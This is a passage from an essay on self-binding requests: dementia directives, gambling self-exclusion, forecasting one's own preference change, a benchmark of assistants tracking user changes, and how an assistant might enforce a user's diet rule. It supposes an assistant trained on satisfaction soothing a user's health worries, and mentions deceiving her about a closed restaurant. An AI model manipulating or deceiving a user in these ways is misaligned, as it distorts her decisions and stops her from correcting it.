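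Dworkin thinks that respect for Margo's autonomy requires her doctors to follow the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as comfort and pleasure, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests, and the antibiotics would serve them. But she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so she cannot reconsider and reject her earlier view, as Pettigrew's Brenda did when she converted. Her last competent view therefore stands. Dworkin allows that compassion might still give us a reason to treat her, but thinks that treating her would violate her autonomy.

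Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1995 that the patient as she is now should come first. People who sign directives often know little about life with dementia. A patient with another illness can revise a directive when life turns out better than expected, but Margo can't. Dresser also doubts that most people care about giving their lives a coherent shape as much as Dworkin supposes. Many take each day as it comes, and might want a contented Margo to live. She adds that the rest of us have an interest in protecting people who can still enjoy their lives.

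The point about ignorance is a strong reason to inform people before they sign. But someone may have nursed a parent through dementia, know that patients can be content, and still not want to live that way. That person has made no factual mistake, so if we agree with Dresser in their case, it must be because a living patient's interests can outweigh even a well-informed instruction.

Agnieszka Jaworska takes a middle position in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She agrees with Dworkin that a mere desire doesn't override the earlier directive, but thinks many patients can still value things long after they have lost the ability to grasp their lives as a whole. A person who values something thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and their self-worth may depend on it. One example is Dr B, an Alzheimer's patient who was proud to take part in a research project and looked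 down on the games at his day centre. This value was his own even though he needed other people's help to act on it.

On Jaworska's view, carers should respect Dr B's present values even if they conflict with what he wrote earlier. But if Margo only enjoys her sandwiches and paintings, her directive may still take priority. This seems better than deciding every case by whether the patient can consider their life as a whole. But someone has to judge whether a patient who struggles to speak is expressing a value or only a desire, and the patient's life may depend on that judgment.

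The Dutch Supreme Court considered an even harder case in 2020. In 2016, a doctor had ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. While she still had capacity, she had written that she wanted euthanasia if she had to go into a nursing home for people with dementia. She had also written that she wanted it when she herself thought the time was right, but by 2016 she could no longer give a clear answer. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. When she moved during the procedure, her family held her while the doctor finished.

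The court ruled that a doctor may follow a written request from a patient who can no longer express a will. The patient must have been competent when writing it, and the law's other conditions still apply, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. The doctor should interpret the request in its context, not only by its literal words, and must watch for behaviour suggesting that the request doesn't fit the patient's present situation. No doctor has to carry it out.

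This gives the earlier self considerable authority, as Dworkin wanted. But the condition about suffering protects the present patient, as Dresser wanted, and a cheerful Margo would not meet it. The law treats refusing antibiotics differently. In England, a valid advance refusal binds doctors even when the patient will die, but a refusal is not valid if the patient has since done something "clearly inconsistent" with it. The Act doesn't say whether this includes actions taken after losing capacity, so it leaves Margo's case open.

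### Gamblers who ban themselves

Gamblers can bind themselves without involving a doctor or a judge. In Great Britain, they can register with GAMSTOP, a free scheme, for six months, one year or five years. Every licensed online gambling company must then bar them. They can't cancel during the term for any reason, and the ban continues afterwards until they ask to end it.

Robert Ladouceur and colleagues (2007) spent up to two years following 161 people who had banned themselves from casinos in Quebec. The participants reported weaker urges to gamble, more control and fewer harmful consequences. But the study had no randomly chosen comparison group, and many participants dropped out. People also tend to sign up when their gambling is especially bad, so some would probably have improved without the ban.

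Sarah Nelson and colleagues (2010) interviewed 113 people four to ten years after they had joined Missouri's casino self-exclusion list, which Elster had discussed. Most were positive about the scheme and had reduced their gambling, so their later judgement supported their earlier one. Yet half of those who had tried to get back into a Missouri casino had succeeded, so signing up, and the treatment that some people also sought, may have helped more than the barrier. Missouri originally banned people for life, but it now lets them apply to leave the list after five years.

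### Four common safeguards

These practices rely, to different degrees, on four safeguards: a check that the person had capacity, limits on what the instruction covers, an end date, and a third party with some power to judge whether the instruction still applies.

| Practice | Check on capacity | Scope | When it ends | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings account | None | One account | At the date or total the client chose | The bank, for listed emergencies |
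| Phone limits | None | Chosen apps | The day after the user changes them | Nobody |
| Dutch self-binding directive | Clinician confirms it | Stated circumstances and care | Care ends after a stated maximum | A judge |
| Dutch euthanasia request | Patient must have been competent | The suffering described | No fixed date | The doctor and an independent colleague |
| GAMSTOP | None | Licensed online gambling | After the chosen term, on request | Nobody |

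The safeguards are strictest where enforcement could do the most harm. A person can have a phone app locked overnight without a judge's approval, but a hospital shouldn't detain Rosa just because she once signed a form agreeing to it.

They also address different kinds of change. A check on capacity helps to show that the earlier instruction was not the product of illness or passion. An end date lets a person whose tastes have really changed decline to renew, so nobody has to decide which self is right. A third party can respond to new information or changed circumstances, as the Philippine bank could when a client brought in a hospital bill. GAMSTOP doesn't need such exceptions because emergencies hardly ever require a person to gamble.

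A dementia directive can't use an end date in this way. If it lapsed after five years, the person might no longer be able to renew it, and it would fail in the situation they wrote it for. Much more therefore depends on the third party's judgement.

Alice's rule covers only unhealthy food, but she set no end date and did not say who should decide what happens if a second test shows that she is well.

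## Whether people and assistants can tell how wants will change

Alice could have chosen a sensible end date for her rule if she had known how her wants would change. Her assistant also needs to predict how they will change, because it has to judge whether her latest request reflects a passing mood or a lasting shift.

### The end-of-history illusion

People seem to underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. They asked some to predict how much they would change in the next ten years, and others to report how much they had changed in the last ten. They compared, for example, how much 28-year-olds expected to change by 38 with how much 38-year-olds remembered changing since 28. On average, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. This held for personality,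 values and preferences such as favourite food and music.

In a smaller experiment with 170 people, some said how much they would pay now to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. They offered $129 on average. Others said how much they would pay to see their favourite band from ten years ago in the coming week, and they offered $80 on average.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected that a person can predict no change in each of several things and still expect some of them to change, as Berreby explained on the website Big Think. Suppose each of someone's five favourite things has a 30% chance of changing within ten years. Each one will probably stay the same, so a good forecaster answers "same" five times, but should still expect 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 of them to change on average. Quoidbach and colleagues' method would make this forecaster seem to have an illusion.

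The objection doesn't apply to one of their follow-up surveys, which simply asked 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person and how much they would change. They also expected less change than others remembered. But this survey relied on memory, and Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, criticized the researchers for not following anyone over time.

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) tracked 155 college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. Their personalities, values and scores on a quiz changed more than the students had predicted. Ellenberg's objection could explain some of this, since a sensible forecast leaves out ups and downs that nobody can foresee. But the students also predicted more improvement than they achieved, which is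 harder to explain this way because unforeseeable ups and downs should cancel out in an average. So people may expect to grow into the person they would like to be. Alice, for example, might think that she will soon prefer salad and won't need a rule for long.

Researchers have also disagreed about life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, used three surveys of the same 2,390 Americans, about nine years apart, and found that 36% had expected too little change, 26% too much and 38% about the right amount. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed data from these surveys and found that individuals changed more than they had predicted, even though the population's average hardly moved. They compared this to the lifts in a skyscraper, whose average height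 stays about the same while each goes up and down. Ellenberg's objection seems to apply to this comparison too.

The illusion may not be universal either. In the four studies in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected less change than they remembered, but Chinese participants expected about as much as they remembered.

People probably underestimate how much they will change, but nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the error. An assistant therefore has some reason to doubt a person who says they will always want something, but it can't tell from this what they will want instead.

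### Projection bias

People tend to overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin named this tendency "projection bias" in 2003. It applies to changes caused by passing states such as hunger, as well as to slow changes in taste. In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week. Those who were hungry when they chose were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, even if they would receive it at a time of day when they were usually full.

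The three economists' simplest model treats a prediction as a mixture of two values:

Predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

Here α is the strength of the bias. Someone with an α of 0 predicts correctly, and someone with an α of 1 expects to feel exactly as they do now.

We can apply this to Alice's earlier figures. By her breakfast values the burger is worth −17 and the salad 4. At midnight they are worth 8 and 6. If α is 0.2, this is what she predicts at breakfast about midnight:

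- Burger: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−17) = 3
- Salad: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6

She underestimates how tempted she will be, so she expects to choose the salad and sees no need for a rule. At midnight, when she is tempted, she underestimates her regret instead. She predicts that by breakfast the burger will seem worth 0.8 × (−17) + 0.2 × 8 = −12, but it will seem worth −17. Whether calm or tempted, people underestimate how much their wants will change.

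This may help explain why many people don't ask for commitments that would benefit them. Alice did ask, so she probably understands her midnight hunger better than most people do.

### Everyday preferences over 13 weeks

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) studied everyday wants over a shorter period. They gave 160 people seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 preferences, including how much they liked spicy food and competitive environments. They also named something new they intended to do in the next two weeks, and rated six preferences that this could change. In the next survey, they said whether they had done it and rated the same six again. The full dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

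Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. This happened after 17.5% of the 470 events that had taken place or were under way. The share depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 70% for moves of at least one point and falling to 7% for moves of at least four.

The events did not necessarily cause these shifts, because people may rate the same thing differently from one survey to the next. One check would be how often ratings moved this much when the planned event was cancelled, but Li and colleagues don't report this. Their participants were also unusual, since all but one of the 160 were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

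Participants also predicted how they would rate each preference in every later survey. These forecasts could show directly how well people know their future tastes, but the paper doesn't report how accurate they were. Li and colleagues have released the data and suggest using them to test for projection bias, which should make forecasts flatter than later ratings. Because of Ellenberg's objection, flat forecasts alone wouldn't be enough to show this bias. A better test would be whether forecasts consistently err towards how people felt when they made them.

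### Change or noise

*Moral Change or Noise?* measured how often people reverse a judgement without new information. In each session, participants read about 60 pairs of imaginary patients and decided which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as their years on the waiting list, their number of dependent children and their past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

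On average, participants gave an answer other than their usual one between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They did so more often when some features favoured one patient and some favoured the other.

This measure cannot separate change from noise. Someone who sees a pair ten times and chooses patient A eight times and patient B twice scores 20%, whether the two B answers were random or came last because the person had changed their mind. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked whether each person's models agreed across sessions. They found 147 people who were relatively stable on both measures and 153 who were unstable on both. When models were trained to predict people's answers, their error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For this group, the errors usually increased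 with time since training. But this analysis still could not show whether a given person had reconsidered or was answering carelessly.

An assistant can still estimate how likely a lasting change is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that Alice's taste changed this week. If it did, she orders a burger 90% of the time, and if it didn't, 10% of the time.

- After one burger, the chance of a lasting change is 0.01 × 0.9 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 8%.
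- After three burgers in a row, it is 0.01 × 0.9³ ÷ (0.01 × 0.9³ + 0.99 × 0.1³) = 88%.

The assistant should pay little attention to one unusual order and much more to three. But this calculation assumes her lapses are independent. Three burgers ordered at midnight may all come from the same recurring hunger, so three ordered at lunchtime would be better evidence that her tastes have changed.

### A test of whether assistants notice a change

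Li and colleagues used their human data to help design a test, also called HorizonBench, for AI models. They had language models write six months of conversations between an assistant and each of 360 simulated users. A life event changes several of a user's preferences. The user mentions the event without stating the new preferences, although later conversations sometimes reflect them. The model being tested then has to choose the most suitable of five replies. If the relevant preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits the old preference.

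In one example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup likes the assistant to comfort her with stories. Over the next two months, her restaurant has a fire, she wins a national heritage award, and she comes to prefer step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks the assistant to boost her confidence. The correct reply gives her three steps to follow, while the reply based on her old preference tells her a story.

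The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. One of the four wrong replies to each question was outdated, so it would account for 25% of errors if they were spread evenly. All 25 models chose it more often than that, averaging 29.2% of errors.

This average combines questions generated by three language models, and the results differed widely between the three sets. The outdated reply made up 38.2% of errors on questions from OpenAI's o3, but only 25.7% and 24.6% on questions from the other two, which is about what we would expect if errors were evenly spread. The models answering the questions were only slightly less accurate when a preference had changed (25.1%) than when it had not (27.9%), so most of their mistakes can't come from failing to notice a change.

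Li and colleagues also tried two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences:

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the length of the history was not the main problem. Adding a sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points. As a check, the researchers replaced that sentence with an irrelevant one about clearing out an email inbox. GPT-6 Astra's score barely changed, but Gemini's rose by about 5 points, so some of Gemini's earlier gain may have had nothing to do with the user stating the change.

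Memory tools did not solve the problem. A search tool looks for past messages that resemble the current question, and a conversation about a fire doesn't resemble a request for confidence. The two newer models also did worse when they took notes on the relevant conversations and answered from those, even though they were instructed to record any changed preferences. If an assistant records "likes stories" but not the fire, it loses its main clue that the note may be out of date.

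### What the test measures

The low scores partly reflect how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They gave each candidate question to five models without the user's history, and kept it only if all five got it wrong. This removed questions that a model could answer without knowing the user, and left 9.4% of the candidates. But it also favoured questions where the right reply looks less suitable than the others, which explains how a model can do worse than guessing. When the researchers used a looser filter, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%. The outdated reply made up an even larger share of the errors on that set, 54.3%, so the filter doesn't explain why models choose it.

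The right answer may be hard for anyone to infer, since a fire and an award don't obviously make a person prefer plans to stories. Li and colleagues tested this by showing three people the user's old preference and the conversation about the life event for 60 of the questions, and asking them to choose the new preference from five options. A majority chose the intended one on 87% of the questions. On the 42 questions where all three chose it, the 25 models still averaged only 30%, so unclear questions can't explain most of the errors.

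However, the three people had an easier task than an assistant has in real life, because the researchers had pointed them to an event that was supposed to change a preference, and most events don't. In the human study, 17.5% of events counted as changing preferences, and an average of 2.6 of the six ratings moved after those events. The chance that a given rating moved after a given event was therefore about 0.175 × 2.6 ÷ 6 = 8%, or slightly more if we include events after which just one rating moved or all six did. In the test, 59% of questions involve a changed preference. An assistant that did well on the test by expecting changes could do badly with real users, who would usually want what they wanted before.

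The test also doesn't distinguish a change of taste from a change of circumstances. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a woman who enjoys philosophical discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She may simply have less time, and might want the discussions back if she left the job. Many of the changes in the test are probably like this, because a model can infer a new preference only if it follows naturally from the event. A fair question about Dietrich and List's businessman would be much harder to write, since few people would guess that a plane crash would lead him to devote his life to charity.

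The human ratings are ambiguous in the same way. Someone who rates spicy food higher after a trip may have discovered a taste they already had, developed a new one or found a good restaurant.

### Telling an assistant and showing it

Since one sentence helped the models so much, people could help by saying what they want, though they don't always describe it well. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted their choices in 13 new pairs.

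| What the agent received | Choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A description that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

People's instructions predicted slightly less well than their earlier choices, by less than half a question out of 13. As few as two earlier choices could predict as well as the instructions did. Claude's own descriptions did almost as well as the choices, so these preferences can be put into words, but people left out useful information.

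Choices worked better than instructions for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two worked equally well for the rest. Ellis and Huang also asked participants which of the two agents should act for them. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56% picked it, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong.

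People may also give reasons that sound respectable instead of their real ones. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) suggests that people say they want help with urgent emails because this sounds more professional than wanting to avoid mental effort. An assistant that believed them would probably offer help with urgent emails rather than the ones that take mental effort to write.

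Ellis and Huang's experiment took participants about half an hour, so it doesn't show which method works better when tastes change. It also treats a person's later choices as the correct answer. Alice's earlier midnight orders might predict her next one very well, but she made her rule because she didn't want the assistant to follow them. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when people put too much weight on the present, it may be unclear which preferences are really theirs.

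They also found that when an agent had both a person's instructions and their earlier choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Whether an assistant follows Alice's rule or her past choices of burgers may therefore depend partly on which company's model she uses.

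## What an assistant should do when the requests conflict

Alice has given her assistant two instructions, and the second cancels the first. Published rules from the companies that build assistants cover part of this situation, and European law covers another part.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI wants its models to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, and to remain faithful to what people intend.

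The Spec ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of developers who build products on its models, then those of users. In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) also said that a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank if the two conflict. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. Both of Alice's instructions come from a user, so the second presumably replaces the first, whatever her reason for giving it.

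The new version does let the model raise doubts first. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. By this standard, Alice's assistant should remind her of her rule, then order the burger if she insists.

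However, OpenAI is worried there about a model that guesses what someone would want on reflection. Alice's assistant doesn't have to guess, because she reflected and told it what she had decided. The passage doesn't cover people who ask in advance to be refused.

The Model Spec's new rules on memory don't settle Alice's case either. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one, and preferences it infers from context must never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. Alice said her rule applied to all future requests, so it is more than an inference, but her later message is just as explicit.

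Under this ranking, Alice can still bind herself, but only with a developer's help. Developers outrank users, so a company could build a diet app on OpenAI's model and instruct the model to keep any rule a user has chosen to lock. That instruction would then override Alice's midnight message. The savers in the Philippines similarly needed a bank that offered locked accounts.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that being helpful means more than naively following instructions or pleasing the user, and should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions". They also want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. Both principles support ordering the burger after Alice's second test. At midnight they seem to conflict, unless treating her as an adult includes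 respecting the rule she made.

The constitution also accepts people's reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. At breakfast, Alice would endorse relying on an assistant to refuse her at midnight. On manipulation, the constitution says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would be uncomfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules because rules can lead to poor results in situations that nobody foresaw. But they think firm rules make sense when mistakes would be very harmful, when judgement is unreliable, or when people could gain by manipulating an AI that lacked firm commitments. The last reason applies to Alice. If Claude reconsidered her rule whenever she gave a new argument, she would have a motive at midnight to invent a test result, as Coleridge invented emergencies.

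These documents describe how models are meant to behave. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026), and Anthropic says Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Yang tested how models handle a user's reversal, but the simulated user had never asked to be held to anything. A more direct test would give models Alice's rule, follow it with the same request under each explanation, and count how often they refuse.

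### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The draft that Franklin and colleagues discussed covered subliminal techniques, and the final Act adds purposefully manipulative and deceptive ones. To establish a breach, an authority has to show four things:

- The system used such a technique.
- The technique aimed to distort a person's behaviour materially, or had that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
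- The person made a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

Suppose Alice's assistant learned in training to soothe her worries, as Carroll and colleagues imagined, and she now eats fast food every day. The Act does not require that the company intended to harm her, and it recognises harm that builds up over time. But an authority would have to show what she would have eaten without the assistant, and that its reassurance was manipulative and not merely kind. Records of what the assistant told her would help show manipulation more than they would help show what she would otherwise have eaten.

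The ban also leaves out many of the changes discussed in the previous sections. Christman's test depends on whether the person would object to how their want developed, while the ban requires significant harm. If a recommender used cruel jokes to make Maya love novels, she might object to the method, but she would probably have no case under the Act.

### Alice's request under the five views

Here is what each view implies about ordering the burger if Alice's assistant knows why she is asking:

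| Alice's situation | Informed preferences | Earlier commitment | Meta-preferences | Selves at different times | How the change came about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis was wrong | Order | Order, as the rule has lost its purpose | Order | Order | Order |
| She takes a new medicine | Order | Order while she takes it | Order | Order | Order |
| She cares less about health | No answer | Refuse on a strict reading | Order if she is content with the change | Order, unless her past self counts | Order if she accepts how it happened |
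| She is hungry at midnight | Refuse only if "informed" includes "calm" | Refuse | Refuse | Present self orders, later self refuses | Refuse if she objects to hunger deciding |
| The assistant soothed her worries | Correct any false reassurance, then ask again | Refuse | Order if she is content with the change | Order, unless her past self counts | Refuse |

All five views agree when the diagnosis was wrong or the medicine works. As with Nadia's instruction to avoid the fish, the assistant can delete Alice's rule after the second test but should only suspend it while she takes the medicine.

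Most of the views favour refusing the request at midnight. The clear exception is the view that the present self decides, which favours granting it, as does OpenAI's rule about later instructions.

When Alice now cares less about her health, the case for refusing is weaker, because it depends on either reading her old rule strictly or giving weight to her past self. Verbeek and *Binding the Self* both defend self-binding, but neither gives much support for enforcing a rule against someone whose values have really changed. The assistant should therefore place the order once it has good reason to think the change will last.

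The last case could look identical from the outside. Alice is calm, consistent and content with her new attitude, and only the fifth view clearly treats her differently because of what the assistant did. It matters what the assistant told her. If it correctly told her that an occasional burger would do little harm, her case is more like that of the wrong diagnosis, because she learned something. She learned nothing if it instead changed the subject whenever she mentioned her health.

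An assistant scored on Alice's satisfaction is a poor judge of its own influence on her. It can show her the reasons she first gave for the rule and what it has said about her health since then, and suggest that she ask her doctor. If she still wants the burger, refusing her is much harder to justify.

### When the assistant does not know why

Usually, the assistant will not know which explanation is true. Suppose it has narrowed them down to a wrong diagnosis and midnight hunger. Using Alice's earlier figures, and judging the hungry order by her breakfast values, we can compare the burger with the salad:

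- If the diagnosis was wrong, the burger is better by 8.5 − 4 = 4.5.
- If she is only hungry, it is worse by 4 − (−17) = 21.

If p is the chance that Alice is only hungry, ordering is better on average when 4.5 × (1 − p) is greater than 21 × p, which is true when p is below about 18%. So the assistant should refuse unless it is at least 82% sure that the diagnosis was wrong. But this calculation uses her breakfast values to score the case where she is only hungry, which assumes that her breakfast self should prevail. It also counts a worse dinner as the only harm from a wrongful refusal, when she might also resent an assistant that didn't believe her.

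It is therefore worth asking her what has changed. She can describe a new test result, and her doctor can confirm it. If she says only that she doesn't care any more, the assistant can ask again the next day.

### What a workable binding request would contain

Alice's original rule had no end date and no exceptions. The precedents from philosophy, medicine and gambling suggest what a better one would contain. This is an inference from those precedents, not an established design. She might write:

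"Until 1 March, don't order fast food for me. If I ask you to drop this rule, ask me again after breakfast the next day, and drop it if I still want to. Drop it at once if I tell you about a new test result or treatment, or if my sister tells you to. While the rule stands, refuse to order fast food, remind me why I made the rule, and offer to order something else."

A rule against "fast food" is easier to apply than one against "unhealthy food", which might or might not include a pizza with vegetables. The rule covers only orders for Alice, so the assistant can still buy her nephew a burger or tell her how many calories a burger has.

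The end date protects her if her tastes change. People probably underestimate how much their tastes will change, so a few months seems safer than several years. When the rule ends, the assistant can ask her in a calm moment whether she wants another. It should not renew the rule just because she doesn't reply, since Elster did not count a failure to act as binding oneself.

Unlike an obstacle that only makes ordering tedious, the delay can help distinguish hunger from a change in Alice's values. When she is hungry at midnight, the burger is worth 8 to her and the salad 6, so an obstacle must outweigh a difference of 2 to stop her from ordering the burger. If her values have changed, the burger is worth 5.5 and the salad 4, a difference of only 1.5, so the same obstacle would stop her then too. With a delay, the hungry Alice will probably keep the rule after breakfast, while the Alice who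 has changed will drop it and lose one dinner. The delay should apply only to loosening the rule. British gambling sites already treat spending limits this way, lowering one as soon as a customer asks but waiting at least 24 hours to raise it.

New information should cancel the rule at once, because Alice never wanted to be refused on the basis of a wrong diagnosis. She could lie about a test result, but for burgers the assistant should probably take her word for it. If she regrets lying, she can ask it to require a doctor's letter next time. Reassurance from the assistant should not count as new information unless she can check it elsewhere. KIberblick gives a similar example from the new Spec, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks before paying one if the bank details have changed.

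Naming her sister gives Alice someone who can respond to things she didn't foresee. Her sister can also tell whether Alice sounds like herself, which may be hard for the assistant. Naming someone is optional, and many people would not want a relative to know what they eat.

In the meantime, the assistant could refuse, remind Alice of her rule, or ask about her reason. A reminder leaves the decision with her and fits OpenAI's guidance, but it may not be enough at midnight. A question helps most when her reason is unclear. Alice can choose between these when she writes the rule, such as refusals at night and reminders during the day. If the assistant refuses, it should tell her that it is following her rule. Pretending that the restaurant was closed would deceive her and prevent her from correcting the assistant if it had misapplied the rule.

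Finally, the assistant must still have Alice's rule when she needs it. ChatGPT may drop parts of a very long conversation, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know which parts the model can still access. An assistant should therefore store a binding rule where Alice can read it, and should not promise to keep a rule it may lose.

### The case against binding requests

Alice can open another app, so a refusal is only a small obstacle. That is sometimes enough, judging by the figures above, but she may also switch to an assistant that never refuses her and lose the reminders as well. OpenAI expects developers who impose overly restrictive rules on their users to be less competitive. The same competitive pressure could discourage companies from enforcing restrictions that users chose for themselves.

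Providers also have their own interests. OpenAI says it intends to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time spent that does them no good. Outsiders can't easily check this intention, and delivery commissions could still tempt a company to waive Alice's rule. Showing her each time the assistant applied or waived the rule would make this easier to detect. A binding rule should also never stop her from cancelling a subscription or leaving the service.

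OpenAI's more principled reason for caution is that it doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society. This concern applies less to a rule that Alice wrote herself. But somebody still has to interpret the rule, and the less precisely she writes it, the more the company's views will affect the result.

A refusal can also do harm in an emergency. Suppose Alice has diabetes and her rule covers sweets. One night her blood sugar falls dangerously low, which can make a person hungry, irritable and confused, so her messages might look like an ordinary craving. The assistant should tell her to eat or drink something sugary she has at home, since a delivery could take too long, and to call for help if she doesn't improve. No rule about food should prevent that advice. If she says she needs food for a medical reason, the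 assistant should suspend the rule immediately, even though she might sometimes abuse this exception.

The hardest cases arise when the person was unwell when they made the rule. Someone with anorexia might ask an assistant to refuse every request for a high-calorie meal and give reasons that sound as sensible as Alice's. A later request for a burger could be a sign of recovery, and refusing it would then reinforce the illness. Doctors who help people write psychiatric directives can first check whether the person has the capacity to make that decision, but an assistant usually knows only what the person has typed. It should therefore refuse some binding requests outright, including any rule that could keep a person from eating enough.
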